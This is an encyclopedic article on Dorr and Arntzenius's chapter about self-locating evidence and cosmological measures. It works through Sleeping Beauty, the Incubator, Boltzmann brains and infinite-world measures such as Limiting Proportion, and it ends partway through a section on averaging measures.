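# Arntzenius and Dorr's "Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures"

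## Evidence about one's own place in the world: the debate up to 2016

*Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) is a chapter by the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius about how self-locating evidence (evidence about who, where or when one is) should bear on theories of the world as a whole. Philosophers came to this question through thought experiments about memory loss and duplicated people, and physicists through theories of a universe so large that every possible observation is made somewhere in it.

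Suppose a theory entails that almost everyone who performs a certain experiment gets result B, but we perform it and get A. Our result seems to count against the theory but does not contradict it, since the theory allows that a few people get A and we may be among them. Dorr and Arntzenius start from the difficulty of explaining how such a result counts against a theory, and how much it should weigh against one that is otherwise simple and accurate. Atypical results do not always count against a theory. For example, if a theory says that we will get A while nearly everyone else gets B, our getting A supports it, since any other result would have refuted it. And it would be foolish to reject a serious theory that posits multitudes of strangely shaped aliens just because one has a human body.

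In physics the difficulty goes back at least to Ludwig Boltzmann. In his picture, a fixed, finite number of particles interact forever and eventually come arbitrarily close to every state that their total energy permits. Some of those states contain observers, so every observation a human could make occurs infinitely often. But the great majority of observers are Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived observers formed by random fluctuations, with experiences quite unlike ours. (What "majority" means when both groups are infinite is a separate problem.) Nothing we have seen contradicts this picture. Anyone who concludes that our observations therefore don't count against it seems committed to saying that observations can never count for or against any theory in which every possible observation occurs, and cosmologists take many such theories seriously.

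### Priors and total evidence

Arntzenius and Dorr work in a Bayesian framework. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, and a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. They represent her credences at any time using a prior probability function C and her total evidence E at that time. Her credence in a hypothesis H is found by conditionalising C on E, which gives C(H | E), the prior probability of H and E together divided by the prior probability of E. The prior need not describe credences she ever had. E confirms H for her if C(H | E) is greater than C(H). This can be true even if she has known E all her life, so familiar facts can count for or against a new theory.

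The more usual Bayesian rule conditionalises yesterday's credences on today's news. Meacham's (2008) *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* uses a clock to show why that fails for self-locating beliefs. Someone who sees an accurate clock read 9:00 becomes certain that it is 9:00. The usual rule never removes a certainty, so at 9:01 she would still be certain that it is 9:00. Starting from the prior each time avoids this problem and also handles forgetting. Dorr's (2008) Oxford handout, *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, had already set out the scheme of priors plus evidence.

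A qualitative proposition, such as "there is at least one physicist", describes the world without reference to who one is or what time it is. A self-locating proposition, such as "there is a physicist in front of me", attributes a property to oneself now. Arntzenius and Dorr illustrate the difference with a hotel example. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms. You remember reading either that all but one of the rooms are red or that only one is, but you can't remember which, and you think the two are about equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours turns out to be red.

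You learn nothing from the evidence "someone is in a red room", because that was certain in either hotel. But "I am in a red room" had a probability of 20/21 in the mostly red hotel and 1/21 in the other, so learning it raises your credence in the mostly red hotel from 1/2 to 20/21, or about 95 per cent. This reasoning seems obviously right. A guest who had come alone would reason the same way, and it is hard to see why the presence of 20 friends should change the conclusion.

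Your total evidence includes more than "I am in a red room", since you can also see the furniture and hear the lift. But the short proposition can stand in for your total evidence as long as the other details are equally probable on both hypotheses, given the colour of your room. The lesson also applies to a purely qualitative hypothesis, such as that there exists a 21-room hotel with 20 red rooms. Given what you remember of the booking, you should become more confident of that too.

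### Sleeping Beauty and the counting of observers

Other cases, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, have divided opinion far more than the hotel. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought this problem to philosophers' attention. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes you forget it. How confident should you be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? One answer is 1/2, since that was your credence beforehand and you knew all along that you would wake. Elga's answer is 1/3. He argues that you should think heads and tails equally likely if you learned that it was Monday, and Monday and Tuesday equally likely if you learned that the coin had landed tails. So heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and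 tails-and-Tuesday all deserve the same credence, 1/3. David Lewis defended 1/2 in 2001, which commits him to holding that your credence in heads should rise to 2/3 if you then learn that it is Monday.

Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) gave the debate two general principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Bostrom rejects self-indication. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows how the two interact. Suppose that on some hypothesis D observers have exactly your data and the reference class has K members. Under self-sampling alone, your data have probability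 D/K, so the result depends on which observers you include in the class. Self-indication multiplies the hypothesis's weight by K, which cancels the K in the denominator and leaves only D.

The doomsday argument, which John Leslie set out and credited to Brandon Carter, applies self-sampling to birth order. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. A place that early is a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion humans in all than if there will be 200 trillion, so early extinction deserves more credence than it would on the ordinary evidence alone. Self-indication exactly cancels this shift. Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 also relies on counting observers. If many civilisations become able to simulate great numbers of people like their ancestors, and choose to, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too.

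### Can qualitative evidence do the work alone?

Some writers prefer to treat self-locating evidence as irrelevant to qualitative hypotheses. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, named this the relevance-limiting thesis and argued against it. In his wording, learning only self-locating information never makes it rational to change a degree of belief that is not self-locating. He illustrates its intuitive appeal with someone alone at home watching a film she knows by heart. As the film runs, she learns only that time has passed, so it seems that her opinions about what the world is like should not change. Dorr and Arntzenius discuss a version about total evidence, on which only the qualitative part of that evidence matters to qualitative hypotheses.

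*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018, revised from a 2004 paper) defends a rule of this kind that Halpern and Mark Tuttle had devised for computing systems. The rule assigns probabilities to whole histories, and an agent discards only those incompatible with her present state. Beauty's waking is compatible with both the heads history and the tails history, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Meacham's rule does the same with possible worlds, then divides the credence in each world among the places in it where you might be. One of his arguments, directed at Elga, is that if extra copies of you raise your credence in a world, then even a slight suspicion that someone keeps making brains in vats with your experiences should grow into near certainty.

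Defenders of such a view respond to the hotel case by pointing out that your qualitative evidence is much richer than "someone is in a red room". It includes the exact pattern of light and shade that the person sees, the sounds they hear and the memories they have, and a description this detailed rarely fits two people. If each person in a red room has a tiny chance *e* of fitting it, the chance that somebody fits it is about 20*e* with twenty red rooms and *e* with one, which restores the odds of 20 to 1.

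Neal calls his version full non-indexical conditioning and illustrates it with an experiment that has from 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally likely. You are one of the subjects, and alone in a room you toss a coin three times and record heads, tails, tails. If you conditionalise only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, the probability that there is one subject is 0.0093, and the probability that there are twenty is 0.0690. If you also conditionalise on that subject having your hair colour, your kind of school and your opinion of rice pudding, the probability of *n* subjects becomes *n*/210, which is 0.0048 for one and 0.0952 for twenty. You would get the same probabilities from the self-locating fact that the experimenters, choosing from a fixed pool of people, recruited you.

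The method works here, but it makes all sorts of apparently irrelevant details crucial. It also has awkward results for Sleeping Beauty. Neal arrives at a credence of 1/3 in heads, because two wakings make it almost twice as likely that some waking has exactly the character of this one. Meacham keeps 1/2 in the original case but considers a variant in which, on tails, Beauty wakes in a black room one day and a white room the other, while on heads a second coin determines the colour of her only room. Seeing black rules out half of the heads worlds and none of the tails worlds, so his rule lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing white would have the same effect. Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, finds it absurd for her to keep 1/2 while her eyes are shut when she knows that whatever she sees will justify lowering it.

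In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) came close to the same thesis. They treat our evidence as the fact that our data occur at least once. They call it a "selection fallacy" to calculate as if we had been picked at random when we have no evidence of such a process. Their example is a model universe of many cycles, each red or blue, and each with probability *p* of containing an observer. One theory says every cycle is red, the other says only some are, and we see red. The probability that someone sees red is 1 − (1 − *p*)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and only 10 are red on the second theory. If *p* is far below 1/1,000, seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 100 to 1. If *p* is 0.9, both probabilities are practically 1 and seeing red favours neither theory, even though 99 per cent of observers on the second theory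 see blue.

### Measuring a Parameter

Arntzenius and Dorr illustrate this weakness with a case they call Measuring a Parameter. On both theories, T1 and T2, the universe has a vast but finite population, but a cosmological parameter is 34.31 on T1 and 34.59 on T2. Many experimenters measure it over the history of the universe, with fair reliability. The expected share of them who get 34.31 is about 1/20 on T1 and about 1/1000 on T2. We run the experiment and get 34.31.

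Surely this strongly favours T1, by a factor of 50 on those shares. (The penultimate version of the chapter gives the factor as twenty, apparently by a slip.) But suppose only qualitative evidence counts, and let *e* be the chance that a given experimenter matches everything else we know about ourselves. If the number of experimenters is far greater than 1000/*e*, it is practically certain on both theories that somebody matches us in every detail and gets 34.31. The measurement then favours neither theory. The same is true of any other measurement, however careful, as long as the rival theories make the world populous enough. Adding more detail lowers *e*, but the same problem then arises in larger worlds.

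Physicists had already raised the same complaint. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, objected that Hartle and Srednicki's rule would end experimental science. They added that the rule would even make it unwise to build a second laboratory, because the results of both would then be less conclusive. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, traced the error to the likelihoods. "Someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be nearly certain, so their probabilities can sum to more than 1. Page would consider only theories whose probabilities for all the possible data sets sum to 1. Hartle and Srednicki later changed their approach. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) pairs each theory with an explicit assumption about the class in which we are typical, and compares the pairs. Dorr and Arntzenius suggest that on this later view it may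 be permissible, though not compulsory, to reason so that evidence never distinguishes between such theories.

Dorr and Arntzenius also object that a person who relies on qualitative evidence alone will favour populous theories, because the more people there are, the likelier it is that one of them fits any very detailed description. While matches are rare, the boost is proportional to population, as it is under self-indication. Neal grants this and defends the shift when theories disagree about how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but he thinks the verdict is unclear when they disagree about the size itself. The boost levels off only when a match is nearly certain, and by then we can no longer use measurements to tell the theories apart. We would therefore become confident that we live in a very large world but be unable to find out which one. Dorr and Arntzenius think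 this threatens a "truly paralysing sceptical collapse".

Meacham answers a related worry about his own rule by saying that it arises only for people with peculiar beliefs. He calls worlds that contain subjective duplicates of him "strange worlds" and gives them little credence. That is a fair answer for brains in vats, but it is much less convincing in cosmology, where Bostrom (2002) reported in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the most favoured theories at the time made the world infinite.

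Neal supposes that each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons stores a single bit, which allows about 10 to the power 30 billion different sets of memories. He then generously assumes that the observable universe has 10²² inhabited planets with 10²⁰ observers on each over time, for a total of 10⁴² observers. The universe would have to be larger than the observable part by a factor of about 10 to the power 29,999,999,958 before a second person with your memories became likely. In any smaller universe, his method lets us learn from experiments. He proposes to set larger universes aside, at least at first. He asks why we should strive for a good outcome here if everything happens somewhere. Reasoning that takes such universes for granted may implicitly rely on premises that do not hold in them.

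Dorr and Arntzenius call ignoring large worlds "patently unreasonable". The estimate shows that the problem arises only in worlds larger than people ordinarily imagine, but cosmologists have serious theories that describe worlds of that size, and a person cannot learn whether those theories are true by ignoring them.

One could go further and include in the evidence the exact value of some continuous quantity, perhaps in one's own mental state. Two people would then almost never share the same evidence, even in a world with infinitely many people. Arntzenius and Dorr set this option aside too, because such evidence would have a prior probability of zero. The ordinary formula for conditionalising would no longer apply, and the rules needed to replace it raise puzzles much like the ones about self-location. Arntzenius and Dorr also doubt that creatures like us could get our beliefs to track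 the exact value of anything.

### The chapter and its starting assumption

The penultimate version of the chapter is dated 15 January 2016. Cambridge University Press published the final version online on 18 April 2017 as chapter 20 (pages 396–428) of *The Philosophy of Cosmology*, edited by Khalil Chamcham, Joseph Silk, John Barrow and Simon Saunders. Dorr's name comes first in the published chapter.

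Dorr and Arntzenius keep self-locating evidence, so they need an account of how a reasonable prior treats it, first in finite worlds and then in infinite ones. This question matters only if some priors are better than others, which many Bayesians have denied. Dorr and Arntzenius assume that some are better, partly because of simplicity. They think that, in certain senses of "simple", a person with no relevant evidence should be fairly confident that the world is simple. They expect some readers to find this too rationalistic and to prefer priors that are uniform or unbiased. They reply that uniformity is extremely hard to define, especially over infinitely many possibilities, and that where it can be defined, a person with a uniform prior typically learns nothing about the world from any finite amount of evidence. Insisting on uniformity also means laying down a rule in advance of experience.

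## The 2017 principle for worlds with finitely many observers

For worlds with finitely many observers, Dorr and Arntzenius propose a principle they call Proportion. Your prior probability of having some property, given a hypothesis about the world, should equal the share of all observer-time that you would expect to have that property if the hypothesis were true. Observer-time is the total duration of all observers' lives. In symbols:

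C(I am F | H) = Exp(observer-time that is F ÷ all observer-time | H)

Here C is any reasonable prior, and Exp is the expectation under C, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. F must be a qualitative property, and H must be a qualitative hypothesis on which total observer-time is finite and greater than zero.

Suppose H leaves open whether left-handed people account for 10 or 30 per cent of observer-time, and you think the two equally likely. Then your prior for being left-handed, given H, should be 20 per cent. Everything on the right-hand side of the formula concerns what the world is like, and nothing there concerns who you are. So once you have decided how probable each qualitative description of a finite world is, Proportion determines how probable it is that you occupy any particular place in it. (Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, defends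 a rival principle that divides one expected number by another instead of taking an expected share.)

The principle expresses a limited form of indifference, on which equally long stretches of observers' lives get equal prior probability given a full description of a world. It uses lengths of time rather than the number of observers because you can be ignorant of when you are as well as who you are. Dorr and Arntzenius offer it as a precise version of Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, replacing his question of which reference class is right with the question of what counts as an observer.

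Builes's *Center Indifference and Skepticism* offers a reason to make the shares equal. It defends a closely related principle with the example of two duplicates in two indistinguishable rooms. If you were more confident of being in room 1, your duplicate would be too. Suppose that whoever is in room 2 will soon be tortured. Each of you would then think yourself probably safe and the other probably doomed, although you have the same evidence. This is a good argument for treating people with matching evidence alike. Proportion goes further, because it also spreads prior probability evenly over observers whose evidence differs, which it must do to have any implications for experiments.

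*Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that such indifference principles are a priori rules of rationality. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which "equal" treatment gives different answers depending on which quantity one equalises. Proportion has a similar problem with time. Dorr and Arntzenius leave open whether "duration" means physical time, experienced time or something else, such as how much the observer's physical state changes. A case that Dorr used against an earlier rule in a 2008 handout shows that the choice matters. You spend six seconds in a room with a digital clock. During either the first second or the last, a field you can't detect makes everything in the room run five times faster. If the field comes first, the clock shows 4 for a fifth of a second and 5 for a whole second. If it comes last, these durations are reversed. Anyone who counts physical time should therefore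 raise their credence that the field came first from 1/6 to 5/6 when the clock changes from 4 to 5, which is absurd. Dorr avoids this by counting in "personal time", which speeds up along with the person.

### Typicality, measurements and Boltzmann brains

People often sum up ideas like Proportion by saying that we should expect to be typical. Dorr and Arntzenius warn against this slogan. If a typical observer has only properties that most observers have, we should be confident that we are not typical, since everyone has some rare properties. The same is true if "typical" means average. Typicality for a single quantity could be defined as, say, lying within a certain number of standard deviations of the mean, but typicality "all things considered" is much harder to define, and Proportion doesn't rely on it.

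In Measuring a Parameter, Proportion gives the result that purely qualitative evidence could not. Suppose T1 and T2 agree about what share of observers run the experiment and how far through their lives they are when they do. Then, of the observer-time belonging to people who have run the experiment, the fraction belonging to those who got 34.31 is 1/20 on T1 and 1/1000 on T2. Getting 34.31 therefore multiplies the odds of T1 to T2 by 50, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 98 per cent confident in T1, however many experimenters there are.

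Dorr and Arntzenius then turn to a more controversial case, Brains or No Brains. Brains predicts that random fluctuations will produce an enormous but finite number of observers after the heat death of the universe. Most of them barely qualify as observers and soon die, but there are so many that their combined lifetimes far exceed those of ordinary observers. A few have experiences like ours by chance, but almost all have the unpleasant experiences one would expect in such a place. No Brains is similar but adds a mechanism that prevents these fluctuations.

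Your evidence is that you are sitting in a comfortable room, drinking tea and typing. Suppose that Boltzmann brains have a million times as much observer-time as ordinary observers, and that a negligible share of it resembles yours. Your evidence is then about a million times more probable on No Brains. That alone doesn't mean you should believe No Brains, because its extra mechanism may be ad hoc, and Brains, the simpler theory, can start with a higher prior. But that prior would have to be a million times higher for the two theories to end up equally probable, and the more Boltzmann brains the theory predicts, the harder the required gap is to justify. Further experiments will make little difference unless they discriminate between the theories extremely well.

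Suppose a cosmology implies that most observers with exactly your evidence are hallucinating Boltzmann brains. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out that if you treat all these observers equally, you must either doubt the cosmology or conclude that you are massively deceived. They explore an alternative that gives each deceived observer a smaller share of the prior, for example a tenth of what an undeceived observer gets.

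Giving deceived observers smaller shares causes a problem if, as under Proportion, the shares within a world must add up to that world's whole probability. Suppose one undeceived observer lives on Monday and then dies. A fair coin toss then determines whether the only observer on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). If observers in the same world get equal shares, an observer who knows that it is Monday should have credence 1/2 in heads. If a deceived observer instead gets a tenth of an undeceived observer's share, the Monday observer's credence in heads should be 20/31, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

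### The Incubator

Proportion also has surprising results when combined with the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that your credences should match the objective chances when the chances are all you have to go on. Dorr and Arntzenius show this with Bostrom's Incubator. The world consists of a dungeon with 100 numbered cells and a machine that creates observers. The machine puts one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. It stops if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the machine also puts one observer in each of cells 2 to 100. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see their cell's number from inside. You then step out and find that you were in cell 1.

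By the Principal Principle, heads and tails each have a prior of 1/2. Assuming that all the observers live equally long, Proportion makes the probability of being in cell 1 equal to 1/100 on heads and 1 on tails. So, by Bayes's theorem, your credence in heads should be

(1/100 × 1/2) ÷ (1/100 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/101.

Before you saw the number it was 1/2. The doomsday argument makes the same kind of move with birth order.

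Some philosophers think that your credence in heads should be 1/2 after you learn your number. On one version of this view, it should also be 1/2 before, which follows from the relevance-limiting thesis if all the observers have the same evidence while locked in. Arntzenius and Dorr find this version hard to take seriously, since tails guarantees that you are in cell 1 and heads does not. They think it more plausible that your credence in heads should start at 100/101 and fall to 1/2.

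To get this high starting point, one could treat your own existence as evidence, since you were likelier to exist in a world with many observers than in one with few. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues in this way that a long-lived human race gives you a much greater chance of existing at all. Proportion rules this out, because it gives you a prior probability of 1 of being an observer, provided that total observer-time is positive and finite. One could restrict Proportion to credences conditional on your existence. But to reach 1/2 in the Incubator whatever the two population sizes, the probability that you exist must rise in direct proportion to the population. If it is 1/100 with one observer, it is 1 with a hundred and would have to be 10 with a thousand. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Arntzenius and Dorr conclude that this approach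 is not general enough.

The objection depends on there being no upper limit to the population. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, showed how to avoid it when there is a limit, and Dogramaci and colleagues build on their method. Let N be the largest population in any world being considered. Each observer in a world gets 1/N of that world's probability. The remainder goes to a "null center", which represents the possibility that the world is actual and you don't exist. In the Incubator N is 100, so each of the hundred observers on heads gets 1/200, the one observer on tails gets 1/200, and the null center on tails gets 99/200. Given that you exist, heads has probability 100/101, and given that you are in cell 1, it has probability 1/2. This works for any finite list of finite worlds. But if a prior gives some probability to every finite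 population size, there is no largest population to use as N, and Arntzenius and Dorr's objection still applies.

Arntzenius and Dorr think their opponents would do better to keep Proportion and revise the Principal Principle, by weighting the priors towards large populations in proportion to their size. Heads would then get a prior of 100/101 even though the coin is fair.

Arntzenius and Dorr reject this too, because of what it implies about life in the universe. We don't know how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve in a typical solar system, and if space-time is finite but very large, different answers imply vastly different numbers of observers. Suppose one view says that intelligent life arises in one solar system in a million, and another says one in a trillion. The bias favours the first view by a factor of a million before we consider any astronomical evidence. We would then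 have to be surprised that we haven't met any aliens, yet still be confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems. Arntzenius and Dorr object that life may well be far rarer, and that in our present ignorance it would be unreasonable to give that possibility a very low credence, though they don't consider abundant life an unreasonable hypothesis.

Isaacs and colleagues are less sure that results like this are fatal. They dislike that self-indication turns ordinary observations into massive evidence for vast worlds, but they see some sense in it and don't regard the objection as decisive. It is certainly not decisive if Proportion also lets us draw conclusions about alien life from an armchair, as some physicists have complained.

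### Lizards at Tau Ceti

The physicist Sean Carroll made this complaint in his book *From Eternity to Here* (2010). He considered two theories that are identical except that ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti according to the first, and nobody lives there according to the second. If we reason as typical observers, then on the first theory we should expect to be lizards. We are not, so we seem to have ruled out the lizards without collecting any data about Tau Ceti.

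Hartle and Srednicki had used a similar example, with intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter. They criticise multiplying the likelihood of a theory with H humans and J Jovians by H/(H + J), the chance that a randomly chosen being is human. They object that nobody has made such a choice. They add that both of them are human, and that it would clearly be wrong to apply the factor twice. But Proportion is a constraint on priors and doesn't require that anyone picked us at random. Nor does it lead to applying the factor twice, since a human physicist can already be practically certain that a colleague down the corridor is human.

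Dorr and Arntzenius first ask what Carroll's theories imply about the rest of the universe. If both theories place a quadrillion observers elsewhere, and those observers are equally likely to share our evidence on both, adding ten trillion lizards reduces the probability of our evidence by only about 1 per cent. The objection works only if all observers live on Earth or at Tau Ceti. In that case, if there are 100 billion humans in all and humans and lizards live equally long, the fact that we are human favours the lizard-free theory by about 100 to 1. This case has the same structure as the Incubator, with Earth as cell 1, and Dorr and Arntzenius accept the result.

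To make the principle easier to accept, Arntzenius and Dorr compare four theories. On T0, each solar system has a tiny chance ε of producing life, and any observers that evolve are likely to be human-like, with five toes on each foot and DNA that uses two base pairs. On the other three theories, observers like us also have a chance ε of evolving in each solar system, but a different kind of observer has a chance of 10,000ε. These other observers are lizard-like on T1, human-like with six toes on each foot on T2, and human-like with DNA that uses three or more base pairs on T3. All four theories are equally simple, and on each of them somebody like us almost certainly exists, because the number of solar systems is finite but far greater than 1/ε. If inhabited planets have similar populations, our evidence favours T0 over each of the others by about 10,000 to 1.

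This seems right for T3. If we had known about T0 and T3 before anyone had studied our DNA, finding two base pairs would have strongly favoured T0, just as getting 34.31 favours T1 in Measuring a Parameter. The order in which evidence arrives doesn't normally affect what we should believe once we have it all, so T2 shouldn't be treated differently just because we have always known how many toes we have. The lizards are the remaining case, and Dorr and Arntzenius ask whether it is their scaly skin, their cold blood or their bizarre social structures that is supposed to make them special. They suspect that the more detail one adds, the less T1 will seem to differ from T2.

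This argument is in tension with their remark that it would be foolish to reject a serious theory of strangely shaped aliens because one has a human body. But T0 is as simple as T1 only by stipulation. A realistic theory on which observers everywhere look human would have to explain why evolution keeps producing the same shape, and without a good explanation it would have a low prior. If the serious rivals all predict a great variety of bodies, observing that we have human bodies won't help us choose between them.

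Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, shares Carroll's intuition but denies that it conflicts with the principle. He argues that a name like "Tau Ceti" picks out a star by its relation to us. If you point at a distant star and call it "Psi", the hypothesis that trillions of lizards live at Psi amounts to the hypothesis that they live at the star you are pointing at, and so not where you are. Given that hypothesis, you should not expect to be a lizard, even if most observers are lizards.

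Schwarz is right about Carroll's wording, and Proportion applies only to qualitative hypotheses anyway. But the improbability remains. Suppose again that two possible worlds each contain 100 billion humans, that one also contains ten trillion lizards, and that the two worlds, described without names, have equal priors. Given the lizard world, your prior probability of being human is 1/101. The hypothesis "there are lizards over there, and I am not one of them" therefore gets only 1/101 of that world's prior. Learning that you are human doesn't make this hypothesis any less probable, but its prior was already about a hundred times lower than its rival's. The two named theories would have equal priors only if the populous world were 101 times more probable than the other, and Dorr and Arntzenius reject that bias towards large populations. Schwarz's point also doesn't affect the comparison of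 T0 with T1, T2 and T3, because none of these theories contains a name.

### What counts as an observer

Carroll's case is more convincing if the lizards have minds very unlike ours. But then it is unclear whether they are observers, and so what follows from Proportion. Dorr and Arntzenius admit that the principle is a schema, with a different version for each definition of "observer". Some definitions give absurd results. If only five-toed bipeds are observers, no evidence could shake your confidence that you are one, as long as a positive, finite number of them exist. If rocks are observers too, the fact that you are not a rock is strong evidence that there are few rocks for each living thing.

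Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a principled sharp line between observers and non-observers, though some philosophers and physicists would draw one at consciousness. They also don't think Proportion needs one. A reasonable prior might give creatures degrees of observerhood or average over several definitions, and reasonable people might do this differently. If each lizard counted for a tenth of a human, for example, our being human would favour the lizard-free theory by about 11 to 1 instead of 101 to 1. They compare observerhood with simplicity, which also has no uniquely correct definition but still helps us choose between theories when one is fairly obviously simpler. For both, they think the right method is to adjust the definition and our judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

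This flexibility makes it harder to refute Proportion with a case like Carroll's, since a defender can always give the troublesome aliens less weight. The flexibility matters less in physics. In Brains or No Brains, the result is almost the same if we count only creatures with whole bodies, or only those that live long enough to develop certain mental abilities, because Boltzmann observers would still have most of the observer-time on Brains and most of their experiences would be unlike ours.

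The definition also drops out when we only want to know how new evidence should change credences that were already reasonable. Let E be your old evidence and E+ your new evidence. Dorr and Arntzenius prove that

new odds of H1 to H2 = old odds × Exp(E+ time ÷ E time | H1) ÷ Exp(E+ time ÷ E time | H2),

where "E time" is the total time that observers spend with evidence E, and the expectations use your old credences. If the new evidence simply adds to the old, each expectation is the share of old-evidence time that also has the new evidence. In the Incubator, that share is 1/100 on heads and 1 on tails, so the odds of heads to tails go from 1:1 to 1:100, which again gives a credence of 1/101.

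In the proof, the share of all observer-time that has E+ equals the share that has E multiplied by the ratio of E+ time to E time. Your old credences already take account of the share that has E, so it cancels and only the ratio remains. The proof needs both E and E+ to entail that you are an observer, total observer-time to be finite, and E to occupy some time whenever E+ does. As long as these conditions hold, it makes no difference what else counts as an observer.

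The rule doesn't determine whether your old credences were reasonable, so it doesn't help with evidence you have always had, such as your number of toes. To handle such evidence, you still need a view of what an observer is. Dorr and Arntzenius would accept Proportion if they had to consider only finite populations. But nobody can reasonably be certain that the number of observers is finite, and Dorr and Arntzenius want a principle for finite worlds to follow from a more general theory that also covers infinite ones.

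## The 2017 account of infinite worlds and cosmological measures

Proportion relies on shares of observer-time, which may not exist in a world with infinitely many observers. If infinitely many people live in black houses and infinitely many in white ones, the ratio between the groups is infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. Pairing off the members of the two groups doesn't help either, because the groups can match one to one even if black houses look far rarer.

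Dorr and Arntzenius begin with Chessboard, a world in which black and white houses alternate across an infinite plain. Each house holds one person, who spends the first twenty years of life locked inside. The doors then open, people look around, and sixty years later everyone dies. Nobody else ever lives. While you are still locked in, how confident should you be that your house is black? Even though the world is infinite, 1/2 seems the obvious answer.

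We can reach this answer by drawing a circle on the plain, finding the share of houses inside it that are black, and taking the limit of that share as the circle grows. If we pair each black house with the white house to its east, the circle's edge splits some of the pairs. The number of split pairs grows with the radius, but the number of houses grows with the square of the radius, so the share of black houses approaches 1/2 wherever the centre is.

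Dorr and Arntzenius generalise this in a rule they call Limiting Proportion. Under this rule, your prior for being F should be *x* if the share of observer-time spent being F within a sphere approaches *x* as the sphere grows to cover all of space, wherever the sphere is centred. The rule applies only if each finite region contains finitely many observers over all time, every observer has a finite life, and there is an upper limit to how far observers travel.

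### The reordering objection

The choice of circles or spheres needs a justification. Both groups in Chessboard are infinite, so we could also list everyone in the order black, white, white, black, white, white, and so on, without running out of either colour. Along this list, the share of people in black houses approaches 1/3. Other lists give 1/4, 99/100 or any other fraction between 0 and 1.

A principle called permutation invariance makes the objection precise. Suppose each observer bears the relation R to exactly one observer, and exactly one observer bears R to them. The principle requires your prior for being F to equal your prior that the person you bear R to is F. The people in Chessboard can be arranged in a line with no beginning or end, so that every third person lives in a black house. If each person bears R to the next, the principle makes it equally probable that you live in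 a black house, that the next person does, and that the person after that does. Exactly one of these is true for each observer, so each has probability 1/3.

But a line in which every fourth person lives in a black house gives 1/4 by the same reasoning. To keep the principle, you would have to assign a prior of zero to Chessboard, or to being an observer if Chessboard is true. The same is true of other infinite worlds, so you would have to be certain that the number of observers is finite. Dorr and Arntzenius consider this a decisive reason to give up the principle.

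*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) concludes that no measure can satisfy all of its axioms, and presents a version in which the observers actually regroup. A machine creates infinitely many indistinguishable observers, each with a red or a blue card in their pocket. When their own clocks read 12:00, each is in a group of three with one blue card, and at 12:30 each is in a pair with one blue card. If you treat the members of your group alike, your credence that your card is blue should be 1/3 at 12:00 and 1/2 at 12:30, even though you knew about the regrouping all along. This case is harder to dismiss than a contrived list because the observers meet and talk. Anyone who takes infinite worlds seriously must either treat the members of some group unequally or accept a foreseeable change in credence.

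Dorr and Arntzenius defend spheres by appealing to simplicity, since a series of growing circles takes few words to define. The list that gives 1/3 includes two white houses for every black one, so the next white house on it is farther and farther across the plain, for no reason except to produce the chosen fraction. A critic could invent a new measure of distance that makes the people on this list neighbours. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the distances used in physics differ in important ways from invented ones, and that reasonable people should be sensitive to the difference. Almost any theory looks simple in a suitably contrived vocabulary, so simplicity could hardly guide us if we treated all quantities as equally natural.

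Emily Adlam's argument against indifference principles, in *Against Self-Location*, also applies to limits over spheres. Adlam illustrates Bertrand's paradox with a needle dropped onto floorboards. The probability that it crosses a crack depends on whether we treat equal ranges of angle as equally likely or equal ranges of the vertical distance between the needle's ends. For a real needle, the way the experimenter drops it determines which is correct, and we can check by dropping it many times. But no physical process determines which observer you are. Adlam concludes that, given a complete description of the world, you may divide your credence among indistinguishable observers in any way that obeys the rules of probability.

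This argument shows that equal shares lack the kind of support that a blindly dropped needle gives to equal angles. But Dorr and Arntzenius rely on simplicity, and we don't need a physical process to justify preferring simple theories elsewhere in science. Adlam's view also has a drawback, because it implies the relevance-limiting thesis for purely self-locating information, which leads back to the scepticism about very large worlds that Measuring a Parameter illustrates.

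### Averaging the simple measures

Sometimes more than one simple rule is available. In Uneven Road, houses stand along an infinite road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting houses within growing spheres gives a probability of 100/101 that you live in the west. If you instead count them along longer and longer stretches of road, adding the same number of houses at each end, you get 1/2.

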